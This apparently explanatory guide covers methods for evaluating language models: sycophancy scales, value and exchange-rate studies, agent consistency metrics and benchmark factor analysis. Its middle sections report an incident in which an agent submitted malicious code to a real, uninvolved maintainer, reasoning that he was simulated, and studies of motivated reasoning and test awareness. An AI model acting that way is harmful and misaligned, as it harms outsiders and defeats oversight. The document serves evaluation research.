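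People reading a conversation seem to see an overall trait. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), 877 people rated chatbot conversations. The ratings fell into three groups (uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement), with correlations of 0.27 to 0.62 between them. But in the conversations used to establish the scale, the chatbot had instructions either to agree and flatter or to challenge the user, so agreement and flattery rose and fell together by design. The scale is useful for measuring how sycophantic a conversation seems to readers, but it doesn't show that a model without such instructions will combine the same behaviours.

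### Changing agreement and praise separately

Scores alone can't show whether one process in the network produces both agreement and praise, but *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* tests this more directly. The researchers used simple arithmetic and facts that the models knew. A user might claim that 18 − 12 is 5, or correctly say that it is 6. If the model repeats the 5, that counts as sycophantic agreement, and if it repeats the 6, that counts as genuine agreement. Either answer could come with praise, such as "You are brilliant".

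A language model processes text in a series of layers, and its activity at each layer is a long list of numbers, *h*. For each behaviour, the researchers took the average activity for responses that showed it and subtracted the average for responses that didn't:

*w* = mean(*h* with the behaviour) − mean(*h* without it)

The result, *w*, is a direction in the space of possible activity. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions match, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in the early layers (0.99) but nearly unrelated by layer 25 (0.07). The similarity between the direction for praise and each of these stayed below 0.2 throughout the network.

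To find out whether these directions affect behaviour, the researchers added a multiple of one of them to the activity while the model was responding:

*h*′ = *h* + *αw*

A positive *α* strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it. In Qwen3-30B, adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by an average of 16.6 points across layers, while the largest change in another behaviour averaged 1.0 point. For praise, the figures were 9.3 and 0.4 points. The effect was less specific in Llama-3.1-8B, where changing praise by 38.8 points also changed another behaviour by 7.9 points.

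In longer conversations where users kept pressing a false assumption, strengthening sycophantic agreement made Qwen3-30B give way about a quarter of a turn earlier, but didn't change how often it praised the user.

This is good evidence that agreement and praise don't depend on a single mechanism in these models. They may still occur together in practice, since training on replies that both flatter and agree could strengthen both. The experiment also used exaggerated praise of the user. Vennemeyer and colleagues later found that excessive praise is mostly about the user's work, so the result may not apply to a model that overrates a mediocre essay.

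A developer who relies on a single sycophancy score could reduce flattery, see the score improve and miss that the model still accepts false claims. Training against agreement in general could also make the model contradict users who are right. It is safer to report each behaviour separately, along with how often the model agrees when the user is correct.

### A test for whether one name covers one behaviour

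Suppose the writing platform wants a single sycophancy score for its chosen model. The score would combine over-praise with giving way, which here means withdrawing a justified criticism when the writer objects. The platform can check whether this makes sense as follows:

1. Define each behaviour and add one that the name shouldn't cover, such as long-windedness. The definitions should make clear that deserved praise and correcting a real mistake don't count.

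2. Measure all three on the same 40 kinds of work, drawn at random, using fresh conversations. Each behaviour needs two different methods. People can rate all three from the responses. For a second measure, the platform can compare the model's grades with an expert's, see whether the grades rise after an objection, and count words.

3. Repeat the measurements to estimate their reliability. If a behaviour doesn't repeat, its correlations with the others will be low whatever the truth is.

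4. Calculate the correlations across the 40 kinds of work. The two measures of each behaviour should agree with each other. If the name is sound, over-praise and giving way should also be more closely related to each other than either is to long-windedness.

5. Change one behaviour and measure the other. The platform can tell the model not to compliment writers, then separately tell it not to withdraw justified criticism.

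Here are some invented results:

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Over-praise, by both methods | 0.65 |
| Giving way, by both methods | 0.60 |
| Over-praise and giving way | 0.15 |
| Over-praise and long-windedness | 0.20 |
| Giving way and long-windedness | 0.10 |

The platform has measured over-praise and giving way reasonably well, but they are no more correlated with each other than with long-windedness. With 40 kinds of work, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.16, so the three low correlations could all be equal. With only eight kinds, it would be about 0.45, too large to settle the question.

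Suppose the instruction against compliments then reduces over-praise from 30% to 12% but giving way only from 22% to 21%, and the other instruction reduces giving way but not over-praise. The platform should report a separate score for each behaviour. If the two behaviours had correlated at 0.55 and each instruction had reduced both, a single score would have been a reasonable summary for this model and this range of work. Before using that score to rank other models, the platform would have to repeat the comparison across models.

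## Test the finding in the setting where the model will be used

The writing platform has so far tested its model with one piece of work and a short request in a fresh conversation. Its customers will use the model inside an editor, with tools and a long history of drafts, so its findings may not hold there.

### Values that belong to the whole model

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made one of the broadest claims about models, arguing that large language models have coherent values, which increasingly guide their decisions. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 23 models and asked each model which event it would prefer, allowing only A or B as an answer. Each pair appeared in both orders, so that a habit of choosing the first option would cancel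 out.

They then tested whether a single scale could account for all of a model's choices. The scale gives each outcome an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*², and it predicts how often the model will choose *x* over *y*:

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*))]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50% and 1 into 84%. The model's choice between two outcomes will vary if their utilities are nearly the same, but it will almost always choose the same one if the gap is large.

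No utility scale fits a model that prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle like this, and the scale fitted larger models better. When questions called for a free answer, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues also calculated exchange rates, meaning how many units of one thing a model treats as equal to another. For *N* units of a good they fitted the curve

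*U*(*N*) = *a* · ln(*N*) + *b*

By this method, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as highly as ten American lives. Because utility rises with the logarithm of the number, a modest gap in utility produces a large exchange rate. If *a* is the same for both goods, a rate of ten to one corresponds to a gap of 2.3*a*, and a change of 0.7*a* doubles or halves the rate. Exchange rates are therefore much more sensitive to small changes in utility than the order of the outcomes is.

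To check that the preferences didn't depend on the prompt, the team translated the questions into seven languages, changed the phrasing, capitalisation and option labels, and put unrelated text before them. The preferences stayed coherent. But in every version, the model's task was to answer a bare question about what it would prefer.

### The same choice in a news article or a Reddit post

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the writing task in which models chose between two options. Before each choice, they added a line telling the model that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. After the options, they added another line asking it to reason within that task and then pick A or B. A neutral version contained only the question. Five models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, made more than 1.2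 million paired choices.

The first experiment compared 15 countries on four traits that are matters of taste, such as "better vibes", and two factual traits, democracy and life expectancy. For each model, trait and pair of framings, the researchers tested whether the choices differed between the two framings by more than chance. They did in 37% of the 300 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Even on the two factual traits, the share was 31%.

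To see whether a change of wording would do the same, they repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with paraphrases and with different amounts of randomness in the choice of words:

| What changed | Comparisons with a significant shift |
|---|---|
| Framing | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Paraphrase | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Randomness setting | 8 of 150 (5%) |

Thirty comparisons is a small sample, but framing clearly had a larger effect than paraphrase. All five models also leaned further towards rich countries under the neutral question than they did on average, and further towards poorer ones in video scripts. A tester who uses only the neutral question is therefore measuring one of several framings, and in this case one near the end of the range.

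The second experiment repeated the utility measurements with 50 outcomes involving human and animal lives, money, world events, AI powers and the model's own future. The overall order was very similar across framings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. Yet 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two framings, and 22% of the 2,500 comparisons were significant after correction for multiple testing. The overall order could still hold because the average change was only 2.5 places out of 50. For example, saving elephants and saving dogs can easily change places, but nuclear war stays near the bottom in every framing.

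Exchange rates between outcomes varied more across the framings. Trhlik and colleagues calculated each rate by setting the utility of "no change" to zero and dividing one outcome's utility by another's. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate across the five framings was 2.47 times the smallest. Across models, this figure ranged from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

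The ratio between two outcomes' utilities can change even if their order doesn't. In an invented example, outcome A has a utility of 2 in both settings, while outcome B has a utility of 1 under the neutral question and 0.4 in a Reddit post. A ranks first both times, but the ratio of A's utility to B's rises from 2 to 5.

The 2.47 figure compares the highest and lowest of five estimates, which would differ somewhat through noise alone. The typical shift between two framings was smaller, at 1.55 times. The ratio between two utilities also grows without limit as the second approaches zero, so the most extreme shifts may mean little. Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, compared quantities rather than utilities. Trhlik and colleagues described the monetary value of a human life as nearly doubling when the ratio between the utilities of a life and a sum of money varied 1.89-fold. That would follow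 only if utility rose in proportion to money, but the curve in *Utility Engineering* is logarithmic.

### How much of the claim about values survives

Mazeika and colleagues can still argue that models' choices follow a broad order, since that order persisted under framings much more varied than those in their own checks. Choices within each framing can also be coherent. Mazeika and colleagues could add that a framing changes what a model writes without changing what it values. Someone with firm political views can write a speech for the other side, and the video script requires the model to speak in the first person as its user. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the framing changes the model's preferences or its estimate of what the user expects.

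Trhlik and colleagues can argue that nobody should report an exchange rate, or the order of two closely ranked outcomes, without naming the framing. This matters most for the conclusions that people find most alarming. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, preventing AI self-modification ranked above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions in the school essay, for two in the video script, and for none in the other three framings. A newspaper that uses the model to draft articles needs to know what the model chooses in articles, whether or not a more stable preference underlies those choices.

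The evidence against a single exchange rate is good, but it doesn't show that framing transforms everything a model writes. In a further experiment, nine models wrote texts on 100 topics in five contexts, and the researchers scored the texts for emotion and personality. The models' ranking changed with the context, but the median difference was only 0.3 percentage points. When a model must choose between two nearly equal options, a slight shift can change its answer.

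### Measuring whether an agent works in the same way each time

An agent may take dozens of steps before it produces a result, so two agents with the same success rate can work very differently. Banerjee and Raichura (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, proposed a Behavioral Consistency Metric to capture this. They applied it to 9,191 recorded attempts by six systems to fix software bugs:

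1. They described each run by twelve features, including the number of steps, the length of the messages, the share of steps spent searching, viewing or editing files, and the frequency of errors and repetition.

2. They trained a program to predict from these features whether the run had fixed the bug. It made each prediction without having trained on that run.

3. They split each prediction into the contributions of the twelve features. If *f*(**x**) is the predicted log-odds of success and *φ*₀ the baseline, then *f*(**x**) = *φ*₀ + *φ*₁ + … + *φ*₁₂. The twelve contributions form the run's attribution vector. A short run might get +0.5 for its length and −0.1 for its errors, for example.

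4. They calculated the cosine similarity *S*ᵢⱼ between the vectors of every two runs and averaged it over all pairs. With *k* runs, the metric is

BCM = [2 / (*k*(*k* − 1))] · Σ *S*ᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs *i* < *j*

A value near 1 means that the same features pushed the predictions in the same direction in nearly every run. Banerjee and Raichura calculated this value over all of a system's runs ("cross-task consistency") and separately over repeated attempts at the same bug ("within-task consistency").

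| System | Cross-task | Within-task | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.833 | 0.807 | 43% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.766 | 0.564 | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 0.814 | 0.897 (only four bugs) | 25% |
| Llama 405B | 0.071 | 0.348 | 26% |
| Llama 70B | 0.065 | 0.305 | 17% |
| Llama 8B | 0.086 | 0.319 | 15% |

GPT-4o and the largest Llama model fixed about the same share of bugs but had very different consistency scores. The Llama systems were much more consistent across repeated attempts at the same bug than across different bugs. Banerjee and Raichura conclude that an agent can act consistently on a single problem and still lack a stable approach to different ones.

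The evidence for that conclusion is not very strong. The predictor has an AUC of 0.69, so it ranks a random successful run above a random failed one 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The attribution vectors therefore explain predictions that are often wrong. When the researchers compared the twelve features directly on a common scale, the large gap disappeared. All six systems scored between 0.28 and 0.54, and the Llama systems were no longer clearly lower.

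Banerjee and Raichura take this as a sign that the attributions carry the behavioural signal, but the predictor could also produce this result. For example, a predictor could use only run length and count anything under 40 steps as favourable. Runs of 39 and 41 steps would then get opposite vectors and a similarity of −1, while runs of 5 and 39 steps would get a similarity of 1. A system whose runs fell close to the threshold would look erratic even if it did almost the same thing each time.

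The effects of model and scaffold are also hard to separate here, because all three Llama systems ran in the same scaffold, SWE-agent. Scaffolds can matter a good deal: Gringras found that sycophancy changed in opposite directions for Opus and Llama. Running every model in several scaffolds would separate the two effects. Training a predictor on shuffled outcomes would also help, since any gap that remained couldn't come from features that predict success.

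The comparison within each Llama system avoids the problem of different scaffolds, and it covers 100 to 261 bugs per system. But repeated attempts at one bug share the same code and difficulty. A good engineer also spends longer on a hard bug than an easy one, so a lower score across bugs could reflect adaptation to the problem rather than the lack of a method. All the runs also involve debugging, so "cross-task" here means across bugs, and the results don't indicate whether an agent that debugs methodically will do research methodically.

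Even a sound measure of consistency would need a success rate beside it, because an agent that fails the same way every time would score close to 1.

### What a model did and what it answered when asked

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The agents had access to the open internet, and the testers had switched off some safety filters. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 did so in 9 of 43 runs.

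In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise. In its reasoning, the model had described the maintainer as a simulated part of the test. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

The institute's researchers then examined whether better information would have stopped the model (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They took the summary of earlier work that a model writes for itself during a long task and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. They let the model continue the task from each edited summary, with a simulator supplying all the results so that nothing could reach the outside world. From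 the same starting point, they separately asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

With about four added statements, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But its behaviour didn't change, and even with all 16 statements it continued to prepare for or carry out the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. Although these rates are rough because there were so few runs (3 in 25 is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 31%), the gap between the model's answers and its actions is far too large to be due to chance.

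The gap appeared in other models too. Six of the seven models compared often continued the attack in circumstances where they answered that it would harm a real person. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

A question about harm may change what the model considers, because it puts harm into the prompt. In the middle of a difficult exercise, the model may never bring it up. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs that continued the attack included any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. The effect of asking would explain part of the gap, but not the runs in which the model considered the harm and went ahead.

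Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 used a kind of motivated reasoning. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it often gave reasons that didn't support its answer. For example, it treated signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence that no human was involved, although many human programmers use these tools. They catalogued 15 types of invalid reason, all of which favoured the conclusion that would let the model carry on. They suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks, but they didn't have enough information about the training to test this.

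For an auditor, what the model said and what it did are separate findings from separate tasks. Mythos 5's statements were evidence that it could recognise the harm, but poor evidence of what it would do halfway through a long assignment. Questionnaires were similarly poor evidence of sycophantic behaviour, but the consequences here could have been much more serious.

### From one incident to a hundred scenarios

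To find out whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and ran eight models on them. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it didn't, the main reason found in its reasoning.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
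| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Mythos 5's behaviour therefore generalises to other exercises of this kind. But the 60% is not an estimate of how often it would take unauthorised actions elsewhere. Every scenario began with a record of failed attempts, which may have made such actions more likely, and the rate in the original exercise was lower, at 9 in 43. All the scenarios were cybersecurity challenges, so they provide no direct evidence about ordinary office work.

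Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have a rate of zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or out of bounds, which is at least some evidence that it tends to hold back. GPT-5.5 mostly met obstacles, so its zero may reflect limited ability, and a more capable successor or an easier target could change the result. Opus 4.8's rate of 8% may also be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs ended early when the model ran out of room for text.

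### Why suspicion of a test weakens the inference

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it would if it took the situation as real, which can distort results in either direction. A test can overstate the danger if the model believes its targets are simulated, because it may then do things it wouldn't do to real people. The test can also understate the danger, since a model that believes someone is checking its conduct may behave better than usual.

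In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described the results of its actions as fabricated, so its 32% result is hard to interpret. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that the exercise was a test of its conduct in only 2% of runs, although it identified the purpose in 45% of cases when the researchers asked afterwards. Anthropic's later models attacked much less often but also recognised the purpose much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues don't credit the improvement to better alignment. Suspicion of being tested has since become very common. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test.

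A little arithmetic shows the effect on the evidence. Let *p* be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, *r*ₛ its rate of bad behaviour in those runs and *r*ₙ its rate in the others. The tester observes

*r*(test) = *p* · *r*ₛ + (1 − *p*) · *r*ₙ

In real use, the model may rarely suspect a test, so *r*ₙ matters most. Suppose a tester runs the model 100 times and sees no bad behaviour. The strength of this evidence about *r*ₙ depends on how often the model suspected a test. If it did so in two runs, the other 98 show with 95% confidence that *r*ₙ is below about 3%. If it did so in 96 runs, only the other four provide direct evidence about *r*ₙ, and they can't rule out a rate as high as 53%.

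This problem arises only if *r*ₛ and *r*ₙ differ, so knowing how often the model suspects a test is not enough to judge the test. The LessWrong user cheema (2026) makes this objection to Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found awareness of a test connected to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit conversations, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that the report gives little indication of how the choices changed. The 43% and UK AISI's 96% also measure different things, since a model can mention a possible test without acting on it.

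To find out whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour, it is better to change the suspicion while keeping the scenario the same. Comparing suspicious with unsuspicious runs can mislead, because the more extreme scenarios may cause both the suspicion and the behaviour. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that covert harmful behaviour became more common after researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and less common after they added it. This is evidence that awareness can cause good conduct in a test, at least in the models studied.

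A model may also distinguish tests from real use without voicing suspicion in its written reasoning. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B that could separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use. As with the probes for grammar, this doesn't show whether the model uses the information.

When a model suspects that its situation isn't real, its bad behaviour deserves more weight than its good behaviour. Mythos 5 called real people simulated, so a model that behaves badly in the belief that nothing is real may do the same in a real situation. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite an OpenAI report that found signs of such a belief in 0.76% of OpenAI's internal traffic from real work. They recommend treating harmful actions in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes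 the situation as simulated.

### Replaying real work through the finished product

The writing platform can avoid much of this uncertainty by building its test from real work. With its customers' permission, it could take 400 submitted texts and run each one twice: once with a short request in an empty conversation, as before, and once through the complete editor with its standing instructions, tools and draft history. People who don't know which response came from which version then judge whether the praise was excessive. Here are some invented results:

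| | Over-praised in the editor | Not over-praised in the editor |
|---|---|---|
| Over-praised in the bare test | 90 | 30 |
| Not over-praised in the bare test | 70 | 210 |

The rate is 30% in the bare test and 40% in the editor. Only the texts with different results contribute to the difference. If *b* and *c* are the two numbers of such texts and *n* is the total, the standard error of the difference is

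SE = √[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*] / *n*

With 70 and 30 this gives 2.4 points, so the editor raises the rate by about 5 to 15 points. The platform can then remove one part of the editor at a time. For example, if the rate falls to 30% without the draft history, the long conversation is probably the cause, and changing the standing instructions may not be the best fix.

The platform should also count how often the model's reasoning mentions a test, both in these replays and in real conversations after launch. If the reasoning mentions one in 20% of replays but 1% of real conversations, the replays may be misleading even though the texts are genuine. It would then be better to have people judge a random sample of real conversations. The platform should repeat this check whenever the developer updates the model, since training that improves behaviour in chat may not change how the model behaves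 as an agent.

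## Use scores from many models to look for shared abilities

Public leaderboards list the scores of hundreds of models on dozens of tests, and anyone can analyse these scores without running a model. Models that do well on one test usually do well on the others, and many researchers take this as a sign that the tests require a shared ability. If they are right, a few scores could predict how a model will do on tasks nobody has tried it on.

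In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed the same pattern in people. Those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed that a single "general intelligence" explained this. His work led to factor analysis, a method of looking for a few hidden dimensions that could explain the correlations among many tests.

### From a table of scores to a factor

The researcher starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test. After putting all the columns on a common scale, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, they calculate the correlation between every two tests. Here are some invented correlations across 200 models:

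| | Mathematics | Science | Coding | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | | | |
| Science | 0.72 | 1 | | |
| Coding | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | |
| Summaries | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

The correlations are all positive, and a single factor can account for them. Suppose each model has some level of the factor, *g*, and that its score on test *j* is

*z*ⱼ = *λ*ⱼ · *g* + *e*ⱼ

The loading *λ*ⱼ measures how strongly the score depends on the factor, and *e*ⱼ is whatever affects only that test, including noise. If the test-specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 for mathematics, 0.8 for science, 0.7 for coding and 0.6 for summaries reproduce every correlation in the table. For example, the correlation between mathematics and science is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

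A test's squared loading is the share of its variance that the factor accounts for. This is 81% for mathematics and 36% for summaries, and the average over the four tests is 57.5%. A factor on which every test loads, like this one, is called a general factor.

Real correlations never fit exactly, so a program searches for the loadings that best reproduce them, often using several factors. Researchers then name each factor after the tests that load on it most strongly. These names are interpretations, and the calculation doesn't guarantee that a factor called "reasoning" is related to reasoning.

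Percentages from different papers aren't always comparable. Some papers report a factor's share of the total variance, which is 57.5% in the example. Others report its share of the common variance, which leaves out the test-specific part, so the same factor accounts for 100%. Principal component analysis, a related method, finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models. It doesn't separate out the test-specific part, so noise in a single test can influence the result.

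### How many factors to keep

Adding factors improves the fit to the data, so researchers need a rule for when to stop. Most rules use a factor's eigenvalue, which is the amount of variance it accounts for, measured so that each test contributes 1. With 12 tests, a factor with an eigenvalue of 3 accounts for as much variance as three tests, or 25% of the total. Kaiser's rule is to keep every factor with an eigenvalue above 1. In parallel analysis, researchers generate many tables of random numbers the same size as the real one. They keep a factor only if its eigenvalue is higher than 95% of the corresponding eigenvalues from the random tables.

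In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) applied parallel analysis to the scores of 96 configurations of recent models on 12 benchmarks, where a configuration is a model at one reasoning setting. The analysis supports one factor, because only the largest eigenvalue (9.53) exceeded its random threshold (1.79). The next was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. But a criterion that compares how well different numbers of factors fit the data selected four. Zhu also cites another team that found eight factors in 60 models by using Kaiser's rule and a target for the total variance. The number of factors depends partly on the rule used to choose it, so it isn't a count of the models' abilities.

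### Separating general from test-specific variance

A bifactor model gives each benchmark a factor of its own in addition to the general one. The score on an item from benchmark *k* is

*y* = *a* · *g* + *b* · *f*ₖ + *e*

where *g* affects items in every benchmark and *f*ₖ affects only those in benchmark *k*. The factors are uncorrelated, so *f*ₖ captures how much better or worse a model does on that benchmark than its general level would predict. On a mathematics benchmark, this could be mathematical skill, but it could also be familiarity with the answer format.

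In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared this structure with five others on more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. They measured how badly each structure fitted the correlations between items (RMSEA, where lower is better) and how well it predicted held-back answers (AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

| Structure | RMSEA | AUC |
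|---|---|---|
| Unrelated benchmark factors | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| General factor only | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Benchmark factors that depend on a general factor | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The bifactor model fitted the correlations between benchmarks well and also predicted held-back answers well. The most flexible structure fitted the correlations slightly better but predicted held-back answers much worse, which is a sign of overfitting. Uncorrelated benchmark factors predicted these answers just as well as the bifactor model, even though they leave out every correlation between benchmarks. The general factor therefore helps to explain why benchmarks correlate, but it adds little to predictions once a model's level on each benchmark is known.

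Hardy and colleagues also warn that many leaderboard entries are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Four thousand entries therefore contain much less independent information than as many separately trained models would.

### Three factors in 2023, one in 2024

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was the first factor analysis of language models, covering 29 models and 27 tasks. Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning. Because 29 models is a very small sample for this method, they repeated the analysis with Bayesian statistics as a check.

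Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They found a general factor on which all 12 tests loaded, plus a smaller one that mixed reading and writing with specialist knowledge. The tests didn't divide, as they had expected, into abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in studies of people. Ilić and Gignac called it "artificial general ability" rather than "artificial general intelligence" because they would expect general intelligence to show up in spatial tests as well as verbal ones.

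The two results conflict less than they seem to. The comprehension factor in the 2023 study correlated at 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning, so a general factor could underlie all three. The *ADELE technical blog*, which presents a different approach to evaluating models, attributes the disagreement to studies not meeting the method's requirements, which include a set of tests broad enough to cover the relevant abilities. If a table contains no tests of next-word prediction, for example, factor analysis can't find a factor for it.

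### Newer models and Epoch's single scale

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed the scores of 156 newer models on 10 widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported one factor, which accounted for 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. They conclude that many popular benchmarks measure much the same thing.

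Their own tests suggest that including other kinds of task would have weakened the factor. Across the models they tested, scores on a visual puzzle that involves completing a pattern of shapes had a correlation of only 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, but 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, another test of abstract patterns. The 0.87 is very uncertain because it comes from just six models. Still, the low correlation with standard benchmarks is a reason to read the 75% as a finding about the 10 benchmarks it is based on rather than about everything models can do.

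Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, goes further and places models and benchmarks on one scale. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the predicted score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

score = *σ*[*α*(*b*) · (*C*(*m*) − *D*(*b*))]

*C*(*m*) is the model's capability, *D*(*b*) is the benchmark's difficulty and *α*(*b*) sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function *σ* converts the result into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get 50%. If its capability is half a unit above the difficulty and *α*(*b*) is 2, it should get 73%.

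The scale can be used to compare models that have never taken the same test. Ho and colleagues had only 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They chose a single number for simplicity and acknowledge that it can't fully describe a model, so they assumed a general dimension and didn't prove that one exists. The scale still predicts scores fairly well, accounting for an average of 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. Its errors had a pattern, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing better than predicted on a coding benchmark and several Claude models doing worse than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images.

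Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a similar pattern from a separate principal component analysis, with one large component and a much smaller one that was borderline by parallel analysis. For their general level, models that score high on the smaller component are good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. This component, "Claudiness", is named after Anthropic's Claude models and may reflect what Anthropic chose to train for. If so, a company with other priorities could create a different dimension.

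### Human abilities as a guide to grouping tasks

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 open-weight models on text versions of 13 psychological tasks instead of standard benchmarks. The tasks included repeating digits backwards, judging what a character in a story believes and betting on whether an answer is right. The first component accounted for 39% of the total variance, compared with 75% for standard benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported two components, but the second changed a lot when the researchers resampled the model families.

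They also tested whether grouping tasks by the usual psychological categories, such as working memory and cognitive control, helps to predict scores. They predicted each model family's scores on a task from its general level on the other tasks, then added its scores on tasks from the same group to the prediction. Adding these scores reduced the error by 3%, with an interval from −5.9% to 6.0%. About 15% of all possible random groupings did at least as well.

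To check whether the test could have detected real groups, they simulated 100 datasets in which tasks grouped about as strongly as they do in people. In 97 of them, the true grouping beat at least 95% of the random ones. This makes it unlikely that the models' scores group as people's do, at least on these tasks. So if a model does well on one working-memory task, a tester has little reason to expect it to do better on another than its general level suggests.

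### When size produces the factor

A general factor can appear even if the tests have no ability in common. Suppose one skill is translating Welsh and another is playing chess, and that a network performs them with entirely separate parts. Larger models are better at both because they have more room for everything. Let the effect of size have a variance of 4 across models, and let each skill also have its own independent variation with a variance of 1:

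Welsh = size + *u*

chess = size + *v*

Each score has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5. The two scores share only the effect of size, so their covariance is 4 and their correlation is 4/5, or 0.8. Subtracting the effect of size leaves *u* and *v*, which are unrelated, so the correlation falls to zero.

With ten such skills, the first principal component would account for 82% of the total variance, more than a single factor did in the 156 real models. A high percentage is therefore not enough to show that the tests depend on a shared ability.

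The correlation also depends on the range of models in the table. If they were all of similar size, so that the effect of size had a variance of only 0.5, the correlation would be 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. Epoch AI similarly notes that benchmarks with results spread over many years show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

Adjusting for size can't show whether the two tasks share an ability either. Suppose instead that larger models develop better general reasoning, and that both translation and chess depend on it. If reasoning improved exactly in line with size, the scores would look the same as before, and the correlation would again fall to zero after the adjustment, but this time the adjustment would have removed the effect of a real shared ability. A drop in the correlation shows how much of it is associated with size, but not whether size improves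 one ability or many.

### Removing the effect of size

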